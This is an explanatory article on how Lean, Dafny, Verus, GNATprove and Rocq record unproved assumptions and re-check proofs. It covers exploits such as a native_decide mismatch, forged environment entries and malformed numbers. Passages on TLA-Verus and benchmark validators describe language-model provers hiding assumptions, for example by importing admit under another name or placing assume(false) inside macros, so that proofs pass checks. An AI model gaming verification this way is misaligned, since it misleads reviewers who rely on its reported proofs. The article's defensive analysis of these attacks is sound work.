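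Szeider's work also shows how an honest author could introduce a false axiom by accident. His tool can read a certificate from the solver while the solver is still running, and compiled code that reads outside input has no matching definition in the logic. If he had given the reading function an ordinary definition, the new axiom would have made a claim about that definition that might have been provably false. He therefore declared the function opaque, which hides its definition from the logic, and proved that his checker is sound for every possible stream of input. A garbled certificate can make the check fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. Because the certificate isn't stored, a sceptic has to run the solver again.

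Lean's approach makes trust in compiled code more visible than some alternatives do. Rocq's `native_compute` also trusts a compiler but adds no axiom. In an earlier formalisation of the empty-hexagon result, the researchers checked certificates with cake_lpr, a checker verified down to its machine code, and a script recorded each verdict in Lean as an axiom. That checker is better verified than anything Lean compiles, but no proof connected its verdict to the statement the script wrote down. With a native axiom, Lean's own logic makes that connection.

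### A mismatch in Lean's own library

Wieser and Carneiro had to add a bad replacement to fool the compiler. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits described one that was already in Lean's standard library. Its post, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, concerns `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. The company's researchers found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review.

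The fault appeared when a program requested a one-byte piece of a string at an extremely large position. By the logical definition, the result is the empty string because nothing is at that position, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the piece was empty, while `native_decide` could prove that it contained text. The researchers derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction in a few lines, and Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks.

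Trail of Bits states that this is not a kernel soundness issue. The kernel correctly derived the theorem from a false axiom. In the post, `#print axioms` listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` beside the three standard axioms, so a user who accepts only those three would have rejected the proof.

The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a repair for the memory error about three hours after the report, and corrected the difference between the definition and the compiled code five days later. Both repairs are in 4.34.0-rc1 and in the stable 4.34.0, which Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) dates to 14 September.

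This case weakens the argument that native evaluation is safe if you trust Lean's core. The core is well tested, yet it contained a mismatch that could be used to prove anything. The mismatch matters less for `bv_decide`. With `native_decide`, whoever writes the proof chooses the program and can make it request an absurd position in a string. An attacker who could supply only a certificate would have to find one that made the existing checker request such a position.

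### Who allows it

Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`, and its *Linter against deprecated syntax* documentation describes a check that flags the tactic. When Rothgang proposed such a check in May 2025, the library's automatic tests did not enforce the ban. Miller noted that searching for the tactic's name is awkward because users can request native evaluation in several ways, such as `decide +native`. He thought Mathlib should also check axioms, but keep the search because it quickly shows contributors what is wrong.

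Mathlib loses little from the ban. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, has the same rule, and says it is easy for him to follow because his proof is conceptual and involves little calculation. The Equational Theories project, a collaborative effort to settle which algebraic laws imply which others, avoided `native_decide` because proofs that use it would not pass lean4checker. Weiyi Wang argued in Moreira-Rosa's thread *About native_decide* (2025) that if Mathlib used the tactic, the idea that Mathlib might be wrong because of it would spread even if it were untrue.

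For engineers who verify processors or cryptographic code, banning native evaluation would rule out `bv_decide` and much of what they want to prove. Böving argues that native evaluation is fine when you control all the code that runs and an outsider controls only the input. Lean's manual similarly describes uses inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy, because the code is fixed and people have reviewed it. It warns that general use can prove false statements whenever the compiled answer differs from the kernel's.

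Native evaluation can also be useful during development. Moreira-Rosa used `native_decide` while developing an automated proof that the kernel could check, then removed `native_decide` from the finished version, which was about ten times slower. When a computation is small enough, `decide +kernel` avoids the problem, because the kernel does the evaluation and an independent kernel can repeat it.

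Some people hope to make native evaluation trustworthy enough for everyone. Verifying Lean's compiler would achieve much of this, but Böving said in December 2025 that the developers do not want to repair proofs every time they change the compiler. He thought a separate evaluation engine, built to be trusted, was more realistic.

AI provers also use `native_decide`. GasStationManager (2025), in *Automated verification of native_decide*, names Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5, and considers most of their uses benign because they tend to be small calculations for the base cases of a proof. He wrote instructions for an AI agent to replace each use with a proof the kernel can check, and the agent eventually succeeded on every proof he tried, including Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Morrison advised people to keep reminding the companies that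 build these provers to turn `native_decide` off by default.

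## How do Dafny and Verus list what was assumed without proof?

Dafny and Verus normally store no proof, so an auditor can't trace the names used in one as `#print axioms` does. The auditor has to search the program for places where its author told the tool to accept something unproved.

These places matter because both tools check one function at a time. A function's contract consists of `requires` clauses, which state what it may assume, and `ensures` clauses, which state what it must guarantee. When checking a call, the tool normally relies on the called function's contract and ignores its body. A lemma is a function that does nothing when the program runs, but calling it gives the solver its `ensures` clauses as facts. If a contract is wrong and nobody proved it, every caller can still pass its own check.

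### What `dafny audit` reports

The `dafny audit` command lists constructs that weaken what verification guarantees. Dafny's reference manual describes the command as still under development and gives eight kinds of finding:

| What the author wrote | What Dafny accepts unproved | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A declaration with the `{:axiom}` attribute, usually a lemma with no body | Its contract | Write a proof |
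| Any other declaration with an `ensures` clause and no body | The `ensures` clause | Write the body |
| An `assume` statement | The stated fact, from that point on | Change it to `assert` and prove it, or to `expect`, which tests it when the program runs |
| A declaration with `{:verify false}` | Everything Dafny would have checked in it | Remove the attribute and prove it |
| A declaration with `{:extern}`, for code in another language, and a `requires` or `ensures` clause | That both sides keep to the contract | Test the outside code |
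| A `forall` statement, which proves a fact for many values at once, with no body | Its conclusion | Write the proof |
| A loop with no body | The loop's invariants, in the code after it | Write the loop |
| A method with `decreases *` | Nothing, but the method may run forever | Confirm that this is intended |

Missing bodies are common in honest work because Dafny lets programmers check a program's overall design before they fill in the parts. However, Dafny will not compile a program that contains an `assume` statement unless the programmer labels the statement with the `{:axiom}` attribute.

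The audit parses the program and checks its types, but it doesn't call the solver. A program whose proofs all fail can therefore have no audit findings, so a reviewer also needs to run `dafny verify`. A text search would flag the word "assume" in a comment, but the audit doesn't because it works on the parsed program.

By default, Dafny shows the findings in the terminal as warnings. The `--report-file` option writes them to a file instead, as plain text, a web page, a Markdown table or a Markdown document in the style of an internet standard. Dafny chooses the format from the file's extension unless the user sets `--report-format`.

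`dafny audit` returns exit code 0 (success) even when it has findings, so an automated build that only runs this command will never fail because of an assumption. With the `--compare-report` option, Dafny compares the report it would have written with a saved one and returns exit code 2 if they differ. If the team saves a report it has reviewed, the build fails when anyone adds an assumption. It also fails when someone removes one, which keeps the saved report up to date.

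### A worked example in Dafny

The method below picks a random number n under a limit and returns n and the sum 1 + 2 + … + n, which is n(n + 1)/2. Integer division rounds down, so the proof relies on n(n + 1) being even.

```
lemma {:axiom} ProductEven(n: nat)
  ensures n * (n + 1) % 2 == 0

method {:extern} RandomBelow(limit: nat) returns (r: nat)
  requires limit > 0
  ensures r < limit

method RandomSum(limit: nat) returns (n: nat, t: nat)
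  requires limit > 0
  ensures n < limit
  ensures 2 * t == n * (n + 1)
{
  n := RandomBelow(limit);
  ProductEven(n);
  t := n * (n + 1) / 2;
}
```

Applying the manual's rules by hand gives findings for two declarations:

| Declaration | Reason for the finding | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| `ProductEven` | It has the `{:axiom}` attribute | Prove it, which removes the finding |
| `RandomBelow` | It is outside code with a contract | Read and test the outside code, then accept the finding or shrink the contract |

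People will use the `RandomSum` method, but it does not appear in the report, and the findings do not connect it to the two declarations it depends on.

The lemma is true and has a short proof by induction. For n = 0, the product is 0, which is even. For larger n, n(n + 1) = (n − 1)n + 2n, so if (n − 1)n is even, n(n + 1) is too. In Dafny, the proof is written as a lemma that calls itself on n − 1.

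Dafny can't prove anything about `RandomBelow`, since its code is in another language. If the program compiles to Python, the outside code might call `random.randint(0, limit)`, which can return the limit itself. With a limit of 10, `RandomSum` could then return 10, although Dafny verified that its result is below 10. Giving `RandomBelow` a Dafny body would not help, because Dafny can use the body for reasoning but the compiled program still runs the outside code.

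An older option, `-testContracts:Externs`, adds run-time contract checks around every call to outside code. The program would then stop when it received a 10. The newer, experimental `--test-assumptions` option adds run-time checks for unverified assumptions where Dafny can compile them. Both options check only the values that come up while the program runs.

A better remedy is to assume less about the outside code. `RandomBelow` could return any natural number, and `RandomSum` could divide that number by the limit and use the remainder, which is always below the limit. The outside method would then need no `requires` or `ensures` clause and would no longer appear in the audit.

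However, Dafny would still make assumptions about the method. Its declared result type is a natural number, so Dafny assumes that the result is never negative. The method also has no `modifies` clause, which would list the objects it may change, so Dafny assumes when verifying callers that it leaves existing objects unchanged. An outside method that overwrote an array could break a verified caller without appearing in the report.

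The saved report might also stay the same when a contract changes. If someone changed the contract of `RandomBelow` from `r < limit` to `false`, callers could prove anything, but the method would still match the same audit rule. Reviewers therefore need to watch for edits to the contracts of declarations they have already accepted.

### What the Dafny audit leaves out

Some assumptions come from how the user runs Dafny. By default, `dafny verify` checks only the files on the command line. If `a.dfy` includes `b.dfy` and uses a lemma from it, a run on `a.dfy` can succeed even if the lemma's proof would fail. The audit does not list the lemma, because it has a body. The `--verify-included-files` option makes Dafny check included files too, except those passed as libraries.

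Some Dafny options can make a proof unsound. The manual warns against using different values of `-allocated`, which controls what Dafny assumes about whether objects exist, in different files of one project. The `--prelude` option replaces the file of background axioms that Dafny uses to translate programs for the solver. None of the eight findings covers these options. A team can record its options in Dafny's project file so a reviewer can see them, but options on the command line override that file.

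Dafny's `-noCheating:1` option (`/noCheating:1` in Debian's manual page) turns every `assume` into an `assert`, which the solver must prove. It also drops free invariants, which are facts about a loop that Dafny would otherwise accept unchecked. If the program still verifies, the assumptions were unnecessary. The option belongs to an old command style that Dafny still supports but discourages. Going by its description, it would not affect either finding in the example, since neither is an `assume` statement or a free invariant.

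### How Verus marks trusted code

Verus uses a different set of markers. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components*, a page of the official guide, names these:

- `assume` states a fact, and Verus accepts it.
- `#[verifier::external_body]` makes Verus accept a function's contract without checking its body. On a proof function, which is Verus's version of a lemma, this creates an axiom.
- `external_fn_specification` gives a contract to a function that already exists elsewhere.
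- `#[verifier::external]` makes Verus ignore an item entirely.

The guide also describes `assume_specification`, which attaches a contract to an existing function, such as one in Rust's standard library, without a wrapper. *TLA-Verus* (2026), a paper on proofs generated by language models, also mentions `admit`, which accepts the current goal without proof.

Here are the two trusted declarations from the Dafny example, written in Verus:

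```
#[verifier::external_body]
proof fn product_even(n: nat)
    ensures n * (n + 1) % 2 == 0,
{
}

#[verifier::external_body]
fn random_below(limit: u32) -> (r: u32)
    requires limit > 0,
    ensures r < limit,
{
    rand::random_range(0..limit)
}
```

The function that calls them is much like `RandomSum`, with a few extra lines to show that the multiplication fits in a machine integer. *TLA-Verus* points out that Verus can count functions as verified and report no errors while the proof assumes what it should prove. The reviewer can get a list like Dafny's by searching the source for the markers, which here finds two uses of `external_body`.

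To check `product_even`, the reviewer deletes the attribute and writes the same induction proof. Verus then checks the body and reports an error if the proof doesn't work. The reviewer can check `random_below` by reading its trusted body, which is written in Rust. The range `0..limit` excludes the limit, as the contract requires, whereas `0..=limit` would include it.

Some trusted contracts are harder to find. According to Verus' *assume_specification*, the directive can be in a different module or package from the function it describes, so a search of the function's file might miss it. Verus's library uses the directive to supply contracts for much of Rust's standard library, so a program with no markers of its own can still depend on these unproved contracts.

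Contracts for outside traits need even more care. A trait is a list of functions that many types can implement. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* warns that a contract on an outside trait applies to every implementation, including those in unverified packages that nobody has written yet. A reviewer therefore can't confirm that assumption by reading existing code.

The `external` marker is usually harmless, since Verus reports an error if verified code calls a function marked this way. It becomes risky on a trait implementation. The guide's example is a line that tells the Rust compiler a type is safe to send between threads. Verus relies on the compiler for some of these checks, so the line can change which programs both tools accept, even though it contains no contract to review.

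Verus also has a `--no-cheating` mode. Verus' *Attributes* mentions that this mode flags `assume` statements but does not explain how it treats the other markers. Before relying on it, a team should run it on a small file that contains one of each marker.

### Searching for markers and counting lines

A plain-text search of Verus code can miss unproved assumptions. The same trusted wrapper can also be written `#[verus_verify(external_body)]`, in a newer annotation style that Verus documents. *TLA-Verus* gives examples of disguised assumptions, such as importing `admit` under the name `shh` or putting `assume(false)` inside a macro, a template that Rust expands during compilation. Its checks compare the finished file with the original task and reject any new marker. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a similar comparison, and its list of markers includes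 `axiom`, which the guide's list omits.

The code Verus checks can also differ from the code that runs, even without any of these markers. A setting called `verus_only` is on while Verus checks a program and normally off when Rust compiles it. Verus recommends it for imports that only the proofs need, but an author could also use it to give the verifier one version of a function and the compiler another. Reviewers should check what depends on this setting, even in a program with no `assume`.

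The Verus project also has a tool that counts the lines of trusted, specification, proof and executable code. The counts indicate how much a reviewer has to read. Reviewers need to read the trusted code and the specifications, but can mostly skip the proofs, which Verus checks.

The total is a poor measure of risk, though. *TLA-Verus* gives the example of a trusted proof function whose contract is `ensures false`, which takes up only a few lines but makes any claim provable. Counts of assumptions have the same problem. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), the first version of a verified linked list contained only nine `assume` statements, but all nine concerned whether the program could still reach every node after changing the list. A linked list that loses its nodes is useless, so the assumptions covered much of what people would want verified.

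### Scanning the program and tracing a proof

`dafny audit` and the Verus searches scan a program and report every assumption they find, whether or not any result depends on it. The list doesn't distinguish an unused axiom from one that every important result depends on. Lean's `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a single theorem depends on, so a grader can judge each result separately. For example, *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write verified software in Lean, runs the command on every theorem it scores and checks the axioms against an allow-list.

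Audits that rely on a scan usually separate the files that may contain axioms from those that may not. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025), a set of mathematics problems in Dafny, has a validator that rejects any solution containing `assume` or the `{:axiom}` attribute but allows axioms in its library files. This works as long as every library axiom is true. If one were later found to be false, every solution would be in doubt, because the scan would not show which ones had used it.

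Scanning has the advantage that it finds assumptions in code nobody has verified yet, provided the source doesn't hide them.

Dafny's proof-dependency analysis, introduced in 2023 for version 4.4, can provide part of what a trace would. When the solver finds no case where facts A, B and C hold but the goal G is false, it can also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a smaller set of claims that already conflict. If the core consists of A, C and "G is false", the proof did not need B. Dafny then maps the core back to parts of the program.

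For `RandomSum`, the proof that n is below the limit should use the contract of `RandomBelow`, and the proof that 2t = n(n + 1) should use the contract of `ProductEven`. By default, Dafny sends all the claims in a method to the solver together and logs their dependencies together. With `--isolate-assertions`, Dafny checks each claim on its own, so the user can see the dependencies of each one separately.

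This trace covers only one method, so it shows that the proof used the contract of `ProductEven` but not whether that contract has a proof. If `ProductEven` had a proof that relied on another, unproved lemma, the dependencies of `RandomSum` would still include only `ProductEven`. A reviewer could combine the two tools by following the dependencies from contract to contract until reaching something on the audit's list. The result would be roughly what Lean prints, but for Dafny somebody would have to do this by hand or write a script.

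The trace also depends on the solver, which doesn't always return the smallest possible unsat core, so the list can include facts that the proof didn't need.

The analysis was designed mainly to find mistakes in specifications. *Static coverage in deductive software verification*, which describes the method and its implementation in Dafny, compares it to test coverage. A coverage report for tests shows which lines ran, and this one shows which parts of a program the proof used. Dafny can even display both in the same format, as highlighted source code. Each kind of unused part points to a different problem:

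- If the proof never used its goal, the assumptions contradict each other or the code is unreachable. The `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` option reports this.
- If the proof never used an assumption, the assumption may be unnecessary, or a mistake elsewhere may have made it look that way. The `--warn-redundant-assumptions` option reports this.
- If the proof never used a line of code, the line is unreachable or the specification does not restrict what it does.

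The developers' example of unused code is a binary search with no `ensures` clause. Dafny verifies that the search never reads outside the array, but it doesn't check that the answer is correct. The log lists both `return` statements as unused, along with the line that lowers the upper end of the search range. The method would still pass if it always returned −1. `dafny audit` reports nothing here because the program contains no assumptions.

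In the developers' experiments, the analysis added about 30% to verification time. It can also make fragile proofs fail. Dafny sometimes misses a contradiction or a redundant assumption because the core may include facts the proof didn't need. Even so, the developers got useful warnings on every large codebase they tried, and they recommend turning on both warnings as standard.

### GNATprove's justified messages

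In Dafny, a programmer writes an `assume` before the point where the solver would fail. GNATprove, an older verifier for the SPARK subset of Ada, can instead record an unproved claim after the failure. It reports the check it could not prove, and a programmer can then justify the message.

AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* explains that teams need the option of justifying a message because GNATprove can raise false alarms. They should first find out whether a better contract or different settings would make the check provable. By default, GNATprove prints messages only for unproved checks and warnings, but it can write more output to `gnatprove.out`. The guide also has separate advice on managing assumptions.

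Unlike an `assume`, a justification refers to a particular check that the tool tried and failed to prove, so a reviewer can see exactly what was not proved and decide whether the explanation is good enough. If the explanation is wrong, the justification has the same effect as a false `assume`.

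## What does replaying a proof through the same kernel catch?

Lean leaves a proof that can be checked again, while Dafny and Verus normally don't. The simplest way to re-check it is to replay the compiled file through the same kernel. This is useful because some of the stored declarations may not have already passed the kernel.

### How an unchecked theorem gets into the environment

Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, warned Lean users that a few lines of metaprogramming could make Lean accept a proof of `False`. His command wrote an entry called `falso` directly into the environment's table of declarations, with `False` as its statement and a meaningless term as its proof. Lean assumes that the kernel has approved everything in that table, so any later theorem could cite `falso`. The kernel accepted those theorems because they followed from it, and `#print axioms` gave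 no warning.

In Lean 3, the environment was an object inside C++ code, and metaprograms could change it only through approved functions. In Lean 4 it is an ordinary Lean data structure, so, as Carneiro explained in the same discussion, a metaprogram can build one with any contents. Lean also provides an official function that adds a declaration without type-checking it. The documentation describes this function as a temporary workaround for when the kernel is slow, and warns that a buggy tactic could then produce an invalid proof that the kernel never catches.

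Some users wanted to force every metaprogram to go through the kernel when it adds a declaration, but Wieser noted that a program may need to save an environment and reload it without repeating every check. Joachim Breitner's stronger objection was that a metaprogram could replace the kernel itself, so no restriction inside Lean would stop a determined attacker. Sebastian Ullrich, a Lean developer, suggested a separate program that loads the compiled files and resubmits every declaration without running any metaprograms.

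An honest author is unlikely to cause this problem by accident. Wieser worried that badly written code for generating lemmas might skip the kernel, but Carneiro replied that this would take a low-level function that people don't use in practice. A more likely cause is a bug in how Lean handles parallel proofs. The elaborator's environment can split into branches, and a later theorem can use an earlier one's statement before the kernel has checked the earlier proof. If a bug dropped that check before the branches rejoined, the compiled file would contain an unchecked theorem.

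### What the replay tool does

Lean's replay tool, now called `leanchecker`, works in these steps:

1. It reads the declarations stored in a compiled `.olean` file.
2. It sets up a starting environment. By default this is the environment that the file's imports provide. With the `--fresh` option it starts from nothing, and the imported declarations join the list to check.
3. It picks a declaration and first replays any others on the list that the declaration refers to.
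4. It rebuilds the declaration in the form that the kernel takes as input and submits it. If the kernel rejects it, the tool reports an error.
5. For data types, it compares certain stored details with the ones the kernel has just generated.

In a test on Limperg's file, step 4 failed because the supposed proof of `False` was the statement `False` itself, not a proof of it. In a second test file, the kernel reported that the theorem `super_false` was an unknown constant, presumably because its proof cited the theorem itself. Such a proof looks fine in the original environment, where the theorem already exists, but because of step 3, the theorem doesn't exist in a replay until the kernel has accepted its proof.

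Step 5 concerns constructors and recursors. A constructor is a basic way to make a value of a type. The natural numbers have two, zero and "one more than". A recursor is the rule for reasoning about all values of a type. For natural numbers, this rule is induction. `False` is a type with no constructors, which is why nobody can prove it.

The kernel generates this information when it processes a data type, so the first release of the tool skipped the stored copies. Böving asked whether someone could forge a copy, and Carneiro soon posted a file that gave `False` a constructor and passed the check. Kim Morrison, who had written most of the tool, explained that it dropped the forged constructor, so a theorem in the same file that used it would fail. But a theorem in a second file that imported the first would pass, because the tool accepted the imported environment without rechecking it. Within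 hours, Morrison had added the `--fresh` option and the comparison in step 5, which Lean's documentation still describes.

Carneiro thought the underlying problem was that a compiled file records the final environment, not the list of additions that produced it. A replay tool has to reconstruct those additions, and an attacker can look for stored details that the reconstruction ignores.

### How much to replay

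Suppose a file `Lib` contains a forged theorem, and a file `Main` imports `Lib` and uses the theorem. The result of a replay depends on the command:

| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `lake env leanchecker Main` | Accepts `Main`, because the forged theorem is part of the starting environment |
| `lake env leanchecker Lib` | Rejects the forged theorem |
| `lake env leanchecker --fresh Main` | Rejects the forged theorem, because it replays `Lib` too |

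Checking each file against its imports should be as thorough as `--fresh`, as long as every file is checked and none changes between checks. It is also faster, because a computer can check several files at once, while `--fresh` uses a single thread. Morrison warned that running `--fresh` on Mathlib takes a while. A project that trusts Mathlib can save time by replaying only its own files.

### From lean4checker to leanchecker

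Morrison had a prototype the day after Limperg's warning and released it as lean4checker two days later. It had about 260 lines of code on top of the kernel. Morrison proposed running it in Mathlib's continuous integration, the automatic checks that run when someone changes the library, where it would take about six minutes per run.

The core replay code is part of Lean because other tools need it. In *Lean.Replay*, Morrison (2024) mentioned the REPL, a program for sending Lean commands one at a time. Limperg added that the proof-search tactic Aesop uses replay to merge environments from different branches of its search, which seemed safer to him than copying the declarations.

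Lean (2026) included the whole tool in version 4.28.0, released on 17 February, as `leanchecker`. Lean's *Deprecated*, a notice on the old package's page, says that users no longer need a separate download. The 4.28.0 release notes call the tool an external checker, which could mislead people. The tool's own description says that it is not an external verifier, because it uses the Lean kernel.

Lean's manual recommends running the tool in continuous integration to catch bookkeeping bugs and deter simple attacks. Projects on GitHub can turn it on with one setting in Lean's official build action. This seems a sensible default for any project, since it takes almost no effort and does not require anyone to suspect foul play.

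### What a successful replay can miss

Replay and an axiom audit catch different problems:

| Problem | Axiom audit | Replay with the official kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem added without a kernel check | May report no axioms | Rejects it |
| A forged constructor | May report no axioms | Rejects it |
| A `sorry` in an earlier lemma | Lists `sorryAx` | Accepts it |
| A false custom axiom | Lists the axiom | Accepts it |
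| A bug in the kernel's rules | May report no axioms | Accepts it |

An axiom has no proof to check, so during replay the kernel accepts any axiom whose statement is well formed. Replay should therefore accept Trail of Bits's "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which rests on a false axiom. Rute recalled that Wieser had proposed a flag that would make lean4checker reject all axioms except the three standard ones.

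Replaying a proof through the same kernel doesn't catch a kernel bug such as the one Kumar found, because the second run repeats the mistake of the first. Even for Hulin's bug, which needs a metaprogram in the kernel's own process, Lean's developers vouched only for comparator, not for `leanchecker`, which, unlike comparator, reads the compiled file directly.

Replay is also unreliable if building the project compromised the computer. Anne Baanen, a Mathlib contributor, pointed out that a Lean file could overwrite the checker with a program that always reports success. Carneiro had looked for ways a compiled file could run its own code inside lean4checker and found none, short of corrupting the program's memory. An attacker would therefore most likely act earlier, during the build. Böving suggested copying the compiled files to a virtual machine and running the checker there. This protects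 the checker, but the build still needs a sandbox.

### The malformed number

Breitner warned in the 2023 discussion that lean4checker loads compiled files straight into memory without validating them. A crafted file could therefore contain invalid data that the checker would treat as genuine. Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (January 2026) presented a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that used such data. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted it, and `#print axioms` listed only `propext`.

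Hanson's metaprogram defined a natural number whose representation in memory was invalid, so ordinary Lean code could not have produced it. Unlike Limperg's `falso`, this definition went through the kernel. The kernel compares large numbers with fast built-in arithmetic, which gave nonsensical answers for the invalid number, so the kernel accepted both that it was greater than a certain other number and that it was not. This contradiction could have proved any false statement as easily as it proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

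Replay made the same mistake because the invalid number was loaded unchanged from the compiled file. Comparator rejected the proof because it first wrote the proof out as text, which turned the invalid number into an ordinary one for which the contradictory comparisons no longer both held.

Böving, who works on comparator, called the natural numbers a red herring. He thought the fault was that the kernel assumes, without checking, that Lean's ordinary constructors built every object it receives. For example, each expression carries a hash, a short code computed from its contents, which the kernel uses when comparing expressions. Böving was almost willing to bet that someone could build an expression with a false hash and exploit that too. The fault was not in the rules of the logic or in how the kernel implements them for valid data.

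GasStationManager, who develops SafeVerify, released a repair within six hours. Hanson's file needed a definition marked `unsafe`, which can break Lean's type rules. SafeVerify was supposed to reject submissions containing such definitions, but it looked for them after the replay, which skips them, so it never found any. It now looks before the replay. This blocks Hanson's file, but after the repair SafeVerify still read compiled files, so an attacker who could craft one directly might get other malformed objects past it.

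GasStationManager also thought that the kernel should cope with bad numbers if it does its own arithmetic on them. Böving disagreed, arguing that everyday Lean is fast because it is designed for well-meaning users, and that the resulting gaps were probably unfixable or very hard to fix. He thought people who deal with possible attackers should use a tool that never loads the compiled file into the checking process. His argument is persuasive, but it limits what `leanchecker` can guarantee. The tool reliably catches a metaprogram that skips the kernel, but it may miss one that gives the kernel corrupt data.

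Nobody seems to have lost money over this. Hanson noted that his file could in principle have claimed bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a site that offers rewards for Lean proofs. Vadim Fomin, who runs the site, replied that it used play money because he had not been confident that the checking was robust.

### Rocq's separate checker

Böving suspected that similar tricks would work on Rocq's kernel, which also assumes that its objects are well formed. Rocq has long had its own tool for re-checking compiled files, `rocqchk` (formerly `coqchk`). According to *coq commands*, a chapter of Rocq's manual, users may want to run it to confirm that nobody has forged a compiled library from a third party, or to protect against custom tactics, which can contain faulty code and could have produced an incorrect compiled file. Those tactics can't interfere with `rocqchk` because it runs as a separate program.

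By default, `rocqchk` checks the named libraries and all their dependencies, which is closer to Lean's `--fresh` option than to a replay from imports. The `-norec` option checks a library without its dependencies, and `-admit` accepts a library and its dependencies without type-checking them. `rocqchk` still runs basic checksum tests on libraries it loads without type-checking. The manual warns that splitting the work into several runs is less secure, because an attacker could replace a library after one run has checked it and before the next run loads it. Replaying a Lean project file by file has the same weakness.

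`rocqchk` runs as a separate program, but it comes from the same project as Rocq's main kernel, and the manual does not describe it as a second implementation of Rocq's logic. Users should therefore assume that the two share type-checking code and that one bug could affect both.

With the `-o` option, `rocqchk` also prints the names of all assumptions in the libraries it has loaded, so one command both replays the proofs and gives a rough audit of their axioms. The list can include axioms that the theorem of interest never uses, so `Print Assumptions` is better for judging a single theorem.

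According to Rocq's manual page for the command, the `-o` summary also shows the use of impredicativity. This matters because the `-impredicative-set` option adds no axiom but changes Rocq's logic so that it contradicts some standard axioms of classical mathematics. `rocqchk` accepts libraries compiled with that option only if the user passes the same option to the checker.

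## How does an independent kernel re-check a proof?

An independent kernel can reject a false proof that the official kernel would accept again on replay. It first needs the theorem in a form it can read without Lean's code.

### Writing the theorem to an export file

Lean's official exporter, lean4export, produces this form. The user names one or more modules, and optionally particular declarations in them, and the exporter writes those declarations and everything they depend on to a text file. Each name and each piece of a formula gets its own line and number, and later lines refer to earlier ones by number. Reservoir's *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4 using the Lean 3 export format* gives this example in the exporter's older format:

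```
1 #NS 0 Prod
0 #EV 0
1 #EJ 1 1 0
```

The first line defines name 1 as `Prod`, Lean's type of pairs. The second defines expression 0 as variable 0, the variable that the nearest enclosing function introduces. The last defines expression 1 as field 1 of expression 0, which it treats as a `Prod`. Field numbers start at 0, so field 1 is the second half of a pair.

The older format separated items with spaces. In December 2025 Chris Bailey, who wrote the independent kernel nanoda, reported in Rute's thread that the exporter could not handle some Mathlib declarations because their names contained spaces. The current format uses JSON, a common text format for structured data, which can store any name safely.

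Export files are long. In the thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), Hanson counted 572 lines in the export of a one-line theorem about addition. The export of all of Mathlib takes 112.1 million lines and 5.9 GB, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*.

Nobody has to trust the exporter, as ammkrn's handbook explains in the chapter *Export format*. If the exporter garbles a proof, the kernel either rejects it or accepts something that is still a valid proof. If the exporter changes the statement, the user can notice, but only by comparing the statement they wanted with the one the external checker prints back in readable form. Besides the kernel, the user must trust the parser that reads the file and the code that prints the statement, since a fault in either could misrepresent the theorem.

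### Checking a small theorem

Hanson's 572 lines contain this theorem from Lean's core library:

```
theorem Nat.add_succ : ∀ (n m : Nat), n + m.succ = (n + m).succ :=
  fun n m => rfl
```

Here `m.succ` means "one more than m", so the theorem is that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. The proof is `rfl`, which proves only that a thing equals itself. The proof works if the kernel can compute that both sides are the same.

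Most of the export file is the theorem's dependencies: the natural numbers, equality, the `+` notation, and the pairs that Lean uses to translate recursive definitions. The kernel checks these first. The worked example below simplifies Lean's definition of addition to `rec n step m`, which starts from n and applies `step`, which adds one, m times. Here `rec` is the recursor for natural numbers, which handles both recursion and induction.

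To check the theorem, the kernel first infers types:

- A variable has the type that the surrounding function gives it, so n and m are natural numbers.
- A constant has the type that the environment records for it, so `succ` takes a natural number and returns one.
- For an application `f a`, the kernel infers the type of `f`, which must be a function type. It infers the type of `a` and checks that `f` accepts it.
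- A function's type runs from the type of its input to the type of its body.

By these rules, both sides of the equation are natural numbers, so the statement is a well-formed proposition. The proof applies `rfl` to one number, say `succ (n + m)`, so its inferred type is `succ (n + m) = succ (n + m)` for all n and m. The statement has `n + succ m` on the left instead. The kernel now has to decide whether these two expressions are equal:

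| Step | First expression | Second expression |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `n + succ m` | `succ (n + m)` |
| Unfold addition in the first | `rec n step (succ m)` | `succ (n + m)` |
| Apply the recursion rule for `succ` | `step (rec n step m)` | `succ (n + m)` |
| Apply `step` | `succ (rec n step m)` | `succ (n + m)` |
| Compare what is inside `succ` | `rec n step m` | `n + m` |
| Unfold addition in the second | `rec n step m` | `rec n step m` |

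The expressions match, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

The same proof would fail for `succ n + m = succ (n + m)`, although that equation is also true. Addition recurses on its second number, which is now the variable m. Because m could be zero or a successor, the computation stops before the two sides match, and the author has to supply a proof by induction.

Kernels spend much of their time on these comparisons, and the order of the steps greatly affects how long they take. If both sides contain the same slow function call, a kernel that compares the calls first finishes at once, but one that computes them first may run for hours. Lean's logic also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a kernel can avoid looking inside them. Carneiro has shown that Lean's ideal notion of equality is undecidable, so no strategy works in every case, and every kernel rejects some terms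 that the rules would allow.

### Data types and numbers

A new data type needs its own checks because a badly designed one can make the logic contradictory. Suppose Lean allowed a type `Bad` with a constructor `mk` that takes a function from `Bad` to `False`. We could then define a function `f` that unpacks the function inside an element of `Bad` and applies it to that same element. Since `f` is a function from `Bad` to `False`, `mk f` is an element of `Bad`, and `f (mk f)` is a proof of `False`. Kernels prevent this by rejecting any type with a constructor that takes a function whose input is that type.

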